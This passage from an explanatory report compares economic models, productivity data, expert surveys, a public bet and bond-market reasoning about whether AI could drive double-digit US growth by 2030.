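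| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in its modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in its extreme one, both in 2025 prices. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year.

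### What the extreme scenario assumes

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The 14% figure comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and the one-tenth figure draws on a Census Bureau survey of firms. To reach 30% by 2030, AI's share of work would have to rise 21-fold in three and a half years.

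Most of that rise comes late. On the paper's curves, AI's share of work in the extreme scenario is about 3% at the start of 2027, 7% a year later, 17% at the start of 2029 and 30% at the start of 2030. The 15% growth rate applies to that last year, and average growth from mid-2026 is closer to 10%. At the start of 2028, AI's share is about 2% in the modest scenario and about 4% in the substantial one, so the three scenarios would still be hard to tell apart in national statistics.

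According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. Company co-founder Jack Clark doubts that adoption will be rapid. He told NPR that AI will get very good but enter the economy more slowly (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026). McCrory told Axios that none of the scenarios is predetermined (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

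Outside economists who read a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic could benefit from a dramatic scenario, but the paper includes its equations and inputs, so readers can check how each assumption affects the results.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, then ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 who answered all the necessary questions. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19% above that path.

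People's answers depended heavily on the question. Respondents in cognitive jobs expected AI to be able to do about 71% of a list of tasks by 2030, but to cover only 27% of their own working hours. If the second answer is more accurate, AI would affect about 17% of the economy's tasks, slightly less than in the modest scenario.

### Which assumptions matter most

The paper gives exact equations for an economy in which displaced workers find other jobs immediately. Under that simplification the substantial scenario raises GDP by 9%. The next table changes its inputs to their extreme values, first one at a time and then together:

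| Change to the substantial scenario | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +9% |
| AI takes part in 30% of all work, not 12% | +25% |
| Productivity gain is 123%, not 57% | +11% |
| Automation creates no new human tasks | +11% |
| AI works alone in 90% of its uses, not 75% | +10% |
| All four | +43% |

The amount of work that involves AI affects the result far more than any other input. Lowering the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) from this model's 0.5 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 would reduce the final gain only from 43% to 42%. The effect is small because weak links hold output back most when AI can do its own tasks in nearly unlimited amounts, and here AI only a little more than doubles productivity on those tasks.

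The supply of capital matters much more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the gross return on it. They reran the two larger scenarios with other values:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its return | Substantial: GDP | Extreme: GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% |
| 3% (their choice) | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% |
| Any amount at the usual return | +10.0% | +43.3% |

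They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than 3%. They chose 3% anyway because much of the new capital would be computers, which firms can finance worldwide and install within a year or two.

Even so, the amount of capital required is the least plausible part of the extreme scenario. Without AI, the model's capital stock would be about 3.5 times GDP, or $117 trillion, in 2030. The extreme scenario needs 56% more, an extra $66 trillion, and still needs an extra $39 trillion in the lowest row of capital supply. The substantial scenario needs an extra $16 trillion. By comparison, the earlier projection, in which US data-centre investment grows by 80% a year, totals only about $10 trillion from 2026 to 2029. Falling chip prices could reduce the cost, but the model has only one kind of capital and doesn't track whose savings pay for it.

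How easily workers change jobs has a smaller effect on output. If wages for cognitive work immediately fell far enough for firms to employ everyone attached to those occupations, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by 37%. If wages hardly moved, layoffs would increase and the gain would be 29%. The model leaves out the drop in spending by the unemployed, so it may understate how much 12% unemployment would reduce growth.

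In the model, extra research contributes almost nothing. The share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, so a third more GDP means a third more research effort. That effort comes late and has diminishing returns, so it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed path for AI's abilities. Korinek and colleagues say the research effect is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate it.

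### Epoch AI's GATE model

In the Anthropic Institute model, the user chooses how much work AI does. Epoch AI's model of the world economy, which it describes in *GATE* (2025), calculates this from investment. The model runs in a loop:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and software.
2. This raises effective computing, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficient the software is.
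3. Developers use some of it to train larger models, which can do more kinds of tasks.
4. The rest runs those models as "digital workers".
5. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for another round.

In the third step, automation begins once effective computing passes a threshold, and every further tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose machines already do 10% of tasks at the threshold, and full automation needs a million times as much computing. Each tenfold increase would then automate another 15% of tasks, so going from 10% to 30% would take about 22 times as much computing. If full automation needed only a thousand times the threshold, a fivefold increase would be enough.

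Nobody knows the true distance, and the model's users can choose it. The main version also assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. It treats repairing a roof the same way as writing a report, although AI has so far progressed more slowly at physical work.

In the model, rapid investment costs extra. At the default setting, spending the full value of the existing stock of ordinary capital in one year would enlarge that stock by only 73%, before depreciation. But the model also assumes that a single planner decides on all investment, weighs its benefits to everyone and, in the main version, knows exactly how AI will develop. Real companies compete, make mistakes and receive only part of the benefit from their research, so they would probably invest less. *GATE* acknowledges that these assumptions could seriously overstate growth and offers optional settings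 for uncertainty and underinvestment in research.

The paper also acknowledges that the model leaves out shortages of training data, so it may predict automation too early. But it holds technology outside AI constant, which makes it underestimate growth. In the model, AI can do workers' jobs but cannot automate research, so even very fast growth comes from adding machines and digital workers.

### Why 30% automation can give more than 20% growth

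Epoch AI reports that growth in GATE can pass 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated. The extreme Anthropic Institute scenario involves AI in the same share of work and reaches 15%. Changing the extreme scenario's assumptions step by step towards GATE's defaults shows where the difference comes from. Each row keeps the changes above it:

| Change to the extreme scenario | GDP, compared with no AI |
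|---|---|
| None | +32% |
| Displaced workers find other jobs immediately | +43% |
| AI does its tasks in unlimited amounts | +91% |
| Investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return | +104% |
| σ rises from 0.5 to 0.61 | +147% |

A gain of 147% over four years would mean growth of 25% a year, but if automation took 20 years to reach 30% of tasks, the same gain would mean less than 5% a year. The growth rate therefore depends as much on the speed of automation as on how many tasks AI has automated.

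The third row shows the largest step. In GATE, cheaper computing can provide ever more digital workers for each automated task, while in the Anthropic Institute model AI makes a task only 2.2 times as productive. Assuming an unlimited supply of digital workers gives an upper limit, since real chips remain scarce. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps, because extra capital is worth more once AI can do more with it.

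Free movement between jobs matters more with unlimited digital workers. If workers couldn't change jobs, the gain in the last row would fall from 147% to 73%, with all other assumptions unchanged. *GATE* offers only these two extremes and calls free movement relatively aggressive.

The value of σ also matters more here. Epoch AI takes its value from studies that put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the figure in the last row would fall from 147% to 66%. Over four years, that would be 14% growth a year instead of 25%.

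### The models side by side

The next table compares these results with the other estimates and simulations. In the first two rows, the last column shows a 2% trend plus AI's contribution.

| Model | Work AI or other machines take on | Does AI raise research effort? | How capital responds | σ | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI: under 5% after ten years | No | Grows slightly | Fixed cost shares | 2.1% |
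| Aghion and Bunel | AI: 30% after ten years | No | Left out | Fixed cost shares | 2.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI: 4% by 2030 | Barely | 3% more for each 1% rise in its return | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI: 12% by 2030 | Barely | Same rule | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI: 30% by 2030 | Slightly | Same rule | 0.5 | 15.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | Machines: 1.7% of remaining human tasks each year | Yes | Machines improve at their past pace | 0.3 | About 2% in 2030 |
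| Jones and Tonetti, fastest | Machines: rises as they improve | Yes | All machines improve as fast as computers | 0.3 | 7.3% in 2030, from a 2020 start |
| *GATE* | AI: 30%, at no fixed date | No, but growth funds research on AI | A planner invests whatever pays off | 0.61 | Over 20% |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI: all software research, 5% of other tasks | Yes | Higher output pays for more | 1 | Infinite within six years |

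Acemoglu assumes almost the same amount of AI use as the modest scenario and projects a similar gain in GDP, but over ten years rather than by 2030.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate and the extreme scenario both have AI involved in about 30% of work. Aghion and Bunel's TFP gain of 6.8% is about half the extreme scenario's 13.4%, but their growth rate of 2.7% is less than a fifth of its 15.4%. Most of the gap in growth rates comes from timing. If the extreme scenario's 32% gain in GDP arrived evenly over ten years, its growth would be about 5% a year. Most of the rest comes from extra capital, which Aghion and Bunel leave out.

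Charles Jones co-wrote both the Anthropic Institute paper and the study with Tonetti, so the gap between their results does not reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. At the past pace, machines would take over about 6% of people's remaining tasks between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27% of them and helps with another 3%. This faster automation explains most of the difference in growth, since changing σ alone has little effect in the extreme scenario.

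The main difference from Davidson and colleagues' simulation is that AI expands research far more in theirs. In the extreme scenario, research effort grows by only about a third by 2030. In the earlier example, a tenfold jump in research effort raised technology by 31.5% in three years. A large jump in research could therefore add as much to output by 2030 as all the automation in the extreme scenario.

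The simulation's infinite growth also depends on setting σ to 1, which leaves out weak links.

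## What productivity and adoption data show so far

The US economy grew quickly in the summer of 2026, and output per hour has risen faster since 2023 than in the two decades before. But most of that faster rise came from added equipment and from firms using their staff and machines more intensively, with only a small part coming from better technology.

### Growth and output per hour

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1% in the three months. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% two quarters later, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace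 in third quarter* (2026).

The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. It later raised its figure for investment, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software. Part of the upward revision to growth therefore came from changed price estimates rather than newly discovered sales.

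Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.1% outside farming in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It had grown faster in 2024 (3.2%) and 2025 (2.3%), according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The 2.1% figure came out before the GDP revision. If the entire revision belongs to private business, which produces about three quarters of GDP, the figure would rise to about 2.4%. That would still be slower growth than in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI.

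### How much comes from better technology

The San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, publishes a TFP series that also allows for workers' experience and for utilization, meaning how intensively firms use their staff and machines. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, uses this series to compare three periods:

| Period | Output per hour, growth a year | Adjusted TFP, growth a year |
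|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023 than in the period before, but adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) has grown only 0.2 points faster. Investment and more intensive use together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution.

The latest year looks weaker still. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew by 1.1% in the four quarters to mid-2026 before adjusting for how hard people and machines work, and fell by 0.4% after the adjustment. The fall probably doesn't mean that firms' technology got worse. Nobody can observe directly how hard people and machines work, so the adjustment is an estimate and may have removed too much. The series also dates from August, before the government raised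 second-quarter GDP growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. That revision would raise the adjusted figure by roughly 0.2 points, leaving it slightly below zero.

If AI were behind the pickup in output per hour, the industries that use it most should have contributed more than before. Li finds this only in professional services, such as law and consulting. Information, finance and education also use AI heavily, but they contributed no more in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic.

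The timing also points to causes other than AI. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

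Some of the pickup in productivity growth may come from undercounted hours. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) explains that many firms include unauthorized immigrants when they report their headcount to the government, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that statisticians later use to correct the totals. Productivity figures would then include these workers' output but miss some of their hours. If the missing share of hours grew by half a percentage point in a year, measured productivity growth would be about half a point too high.

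### What AI investment adds to GDP

Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Some of the spending goes on higher prices. Carollo and colleagues note that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have risen in price enough to raise overall inflation.

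Much of the equipment is also imported. In the second estimate of third-quarter GDP, computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). A month earlier, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) used the first estimate and described the net contribution as positive but modest.

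Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) claims that AI investment is holding back US growth, citing an estimate that imported equipment took 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. This misreads the national accounts, which add imported chips to investment and subtract the same amount as imports, so buying them leaves GDP unchanged.

The near-zero figure probably understates the boom's contribution. It leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which mostly employ American workers. The import total also includes ordinary office computers and chips that were still in warehouses at the end of the quarter. Early in 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expected AI investment to add 0.4 percentage points to growth that year, according to Kommersant.

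### From adoption to output

In December 2025, 17% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI in their business functions, according to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* reported 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier. If adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month, about 42% of businesses would use AI at the end of 2029.

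A business counts as a user even if only one department uses AI for one purpose, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI plays a part in only 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, which is a better guide to its likely effect than the share of businesses using it. If AI makes that work 35% more productive, as in their modest scenario, and labour earns 60% of income, TFP would be about 0.3% higher than without AI. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to see in the national figures.

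In a survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten reported that AI had so far had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. Small effects may have gone undetected. If AI saves a tenth of the staff 5% of their time, the firm's productivity rises by at most 0.5%, which an executive could hardly distinguish from an ordinary change in sales. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5% a year. That would be a noticeable gain, within the range of standard economic estimates but far short of a several-fold speedup.

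Savings on particular tasks are much easier to find than economy-wide gains. Firms in the western United States report that AI saves them time and money in consumer research, back-office work, sales and product development, according to a February speech published by the San Francisco Fed (2026). The speech argues that AI must spread more widely before productivity growth can rise across the economy.

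Even where people use AI heavily, much of the productivity gain may not reach customers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding and these other steps must happen one after another, and AI speeds up only the coding, the two figures imply that coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release.

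The lack of a rise in downloads may matter more. Software benefits the economy only when people use it, and the additional programs may serve needs that older ones already met. But download counts exclude software that firms write for their own use, and new programs can take years to find users.

### Are the gains delayed or small?

Computers also took a long time to affect measured productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth surged in the second half of the 1990s, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the United States could be in the early days of another surge without people realizing it.

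Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a mechanism they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth 100. In the first year, the firm moves five of them to cleaning up its records and redesigning its procedures for AI. Output falls to 95 with the same 100 employees, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The five have built something of lasting value, but the national accounts don't record it as output. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures make everyone 8% more productive. Output reaches 108, and measured productivity rises by almost 14%, which exaggerates the gain because the first-year figure was artificially low.

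The J-curve can hide productivity gains only while firms are increasing the work that output statistics don't count, such as reorganisation. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, this work would have to grow by an additional 1% of output each year. In a $33 trillion economy, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the third year, more than the country now spends on data centres. Most firms barely use AI, so reorganisation on that scale seems unlikely. The J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth a year, which is too little to hide a boom.

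The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds some support for the comparison with the 1990s. Its statistical model estimates a 57% chance that the economy had entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth by the end of 2025 when it uses labour productivity, but only a 21% chance when it uses total factor productivity (TFP). The same gap between the two measures opened around mid-1996, when firms were investing heavily in computers. The model also does not clearly detect the 1990s surge when it is run on data ending in 1997, although the surge was already under way.

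That is a single precedent, and much of the TFP growth of the late 1990s came from American factories making computers and chips ever more cheaply. The United States now imports much of its AI hardware, so gains in manufacturing it count mostly toward other countries' productivity.

The less optimistic reading is that the gains are small and will stay small. AI may keep saving time on tasks that were not holding firms back, as the software figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities also matters, because AI could speed up research inside AI laboratories but remain of limited use to a hospital or a builder.

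The data so far cannot distinguish between these readings, because nearly every model predicts a small effect while AI is used in so little of the economy's work. But they are evidence against the claim that AI is already speeding up technological progress across the economy.

### What GDP misses

GDP is based on what people pay, so it misses much of the value of free services. If someone stops paying an adviser $200 for help with a tax return and uses a free chatbot instead, the help may be just as good, but GDP falls by $200. If 150 million Americans each valued free AI at $500 a year, the total would be $75 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. If all of that value had appeared over three years, leaving it out would have lowered measured GDP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

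Improvements in quality are harder to measure. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it becomes far more capable, measured real output rises only if statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If those features are worth more than the extra cost, treating the whole increase as inflation understates growth.

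These gaps mainly concern what consumers get from AI. When a manufacturer uses AI to cut costs, the gain appears in the value of the manufacturer's own output. Earlier free services, such as web search and online maps, also went largely uncounted, so the omission hides an acceleration only if the uncounted value is growing faster now than it did then. Such errors could hide a modest improvement, but not an economy producing several times as many new medicines, machines and homes.

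### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

Labour productivity alone will not settle the question, because added equipment raises it too, and so can a recession in which firms lay off their least productive workers first. Several other figures would separate delayed gains from small ones:

| Evidence | If gains were delayed | If gains are small |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted TFP | Growth rises towards the 2% a year of 1996–2004 | Growth stays near 0.5–0.7% a year |
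| Industries that use AI most | They contribute more to growth than before | They contribute about as much as before |
| Firms that adopted AI early | They pull ahead after a weak start | They do about as well as similar firms that waited |
| Software | Releases and downloads catch up with coding | Coding keeps growing much faster than either |

The first row will be informative only if the gain is large. If quarterly TFP figures keep varying as much as they did in the year to mid-2026, an average over the eight quarters of 2027 and 2028 will have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. A gain of two points a year would probably be detectable by then, but detecting a gain of half a point would take nearly 20 years of such data. For effects of that size, comparisons between firms and industries will be more useful than the national total.

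## Forecasts, bets and interest rates

Economic statistics cannot yet show whether technological progress will speed up before 2030, but many people have made forecasts. A few have bet money on theirs, and investors make a similar judgement when they buy long-term bonds.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. It asked how likely each of three scenarios was by the end of 2030:

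- **Slow.** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

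An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, which may be much more than firms use it for.

Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 13% and the public at 18%. The growth figures in the table are medians:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress | Growth a year, 2025–2029 | Growth a year, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | Growth a year, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
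|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists expect economic growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. They expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year overall, compared with about 1% recently. If AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most tasks, they expect 2% a year, which would only roughly double the recent pace of technological progress.

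A five-year average understates a boom that comes late in the period. If the economy grew by 2.2% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 4% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach the economists' average of 3.3%, and by 4.7% a year to reach the AI specialists' 3.7%. The growth forecasts also end a year before the date the scenarios describe. But timing cannot explain most of the economists' caution, because they expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost 20 years to adopt the new systems.

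According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, economists expected slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts often expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these constraints. Respondents saw past growth rates on screen, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled their answers towards the trend.

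### Disagreement about the same AI

In 2025 Tom Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and concluded that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into its sources. About 84% of the spread is each economist's own uncertainty, 16% is disagreement about how much growth the same AI would bring, and only 0.3% is disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

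The last figure is so low because most of these economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more, but raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 percentage points to an overall growth forecast. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario span a much wider range, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

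For someone who thinks rapid AI progress would bring 30% growth, however, the same change in probability would add almost four points. Cunningham may therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people in the industry who expect much faster growth than the survey's typical respondent. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in part of their analysis to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, which hides some of the disagreement about explosive growth.

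The scenarios also leave room for interpretation. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid while another imagines AI far beyond that, and their disagreement about AI would then look like a disagreement about economics. But a separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability and still forecast nearly the same growth. Evidence of faster AI progress does not seem to change economists' growth forecasts much.

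### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In a pilot study by METR (2025), run with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

Like GATE, the study measured progress by the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who converted expected progress in algorithms into equivalent increases in training compute.

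The exact question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require much faster growth. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold over the six years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year to match that in two.

If physical computing grew fivefold a year, it would contribute a factor of 25 over the two years, and the remaining factor of 40,000 would have to come from better algorithms and training methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which would amount to a factor of only nine. Both groups of forecasters thought methods for improving models after their main training were the most likely to speed up sharply.

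The closest evidence since then is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Both that estimate and the top of its range, 2.8, are below three. However, METR compared the past year with 2023 to 2025, not with 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2023 to 2025 was already 1.6 times as fast as in 2018 to 2024, Anthropic has already reached the threefold pace. It would still have to keep that pace up for two full years. The last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027, so a speedup that reached threefold only in late 2028 would come too late.

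METR also asked superforecasters and specialists how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the specialists' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. OpenAI's agents usually fail even at half-day tasks, which suggests that AI is still far from that level.

The two groups remained far apart on the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year, the specialists gave a median chance of more than 18% and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. With only 18 participants, a few different answers could shift the medians, but like the economists in the larger survey, these forecasters disagreed most about the effects of better AI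 on the world.

### Dates for more capable AI

In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published the following month, has much later dates for artificial general intelligence. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

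These forecasts describe different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could learn to design and train other AI systems long before it surpassed nearly all lawyers, teachers and managers. Clark also expects the economy to adopt AI slowly, so even if he is right about 2028, growth could still be ordinary in 2029.

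Forecast dates have tended to move closer. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median year for AI to outperform people at every task was 2061 in a 2018 study and about 2059 in a 2022 one. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 2,778 researchers that puts it at 2047. Another revision that large would bring the date to 2035. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median for AI as important as the industrial revolution from 2050 to 2040. When people repeatedly revise their dates in the same direction, their original dates were probably too late, but even the revised medians are well after 2030.

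### Predictions of double-digit growth

The most dramatic growth predictions come from people in or close to the AI industry. Moll and Imas collect three of them:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond".
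- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, endorsed the post.

All of them have a financial interest in AI. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on it. These interests are a reason for caution, but such people may also know more than outsiders about the next models.

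Their predictions are also not specific to the 2020s. Aschenbrenner's decade runs to 2034, and Douglas refers to the 2030s. Moll and Imas read Douglas's doublings as growth of 100% a year, but doubling twice in the 2030s would require growth of only about 15% a year.

Some economists outside the industry have also become more optimistic. Ma reports in *US, China seen as top AI beneficiaries in new growth forecast* that Nouriel Roubini, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, expects the growth rate the US economy can sustain to reach 4% by 2030 and perhaps 10% within 25 years. His 2030 figure is close to what the surveyed economists expect if AI progresses rapidly.

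### A bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms of a bet that five people made in August 2026. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Including the other pairs, the fast-growth side has staked $60,000 against $240,000.

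The comparison with the previous peak rules out recoveries from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rebounded to 103.5 in a year, it would have grown 15% but be only 3.5% above its peak. The parties also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and the other side gains if it is below. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the chance is above 20%, but the bet doesn't show how far apart their estimates are. The bet also runs four years past the end of the decade. If the chance of fast growth were 20% in total and the same in every year from 2027 to 2033, the chance of it happening before 2030 would be only about 9%. Anyone who expects AI to keep improving would put most of the chance in the later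 years.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

If growth did reach 15%, most people would be much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. Money that arrives only in a boom is therefore worth less today, and the same reasoning applies to lending.

In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that bond prices can therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

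real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth

Here ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer money now to money later, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

If γ = 1, someone who spends $100 this year and expects to spend $130 next year values an extra dollar next year 23% less than one today. They will lend a dollar only if they get about $1.30 back, plus a cent or so for waiting. If everyone expects to be that much richer, people try to borrow against their future income, few want to lend, and interest rates rise until borrowing and lending match. The prospect of human extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

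Governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the rate was 1.6% on both 10-year and 30-year US bonds. Chow and colleagues used the past relationship between such rates and later growth to calculate that the 10-year rate implied average growth of 2.6% over the next decade. They conclude that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

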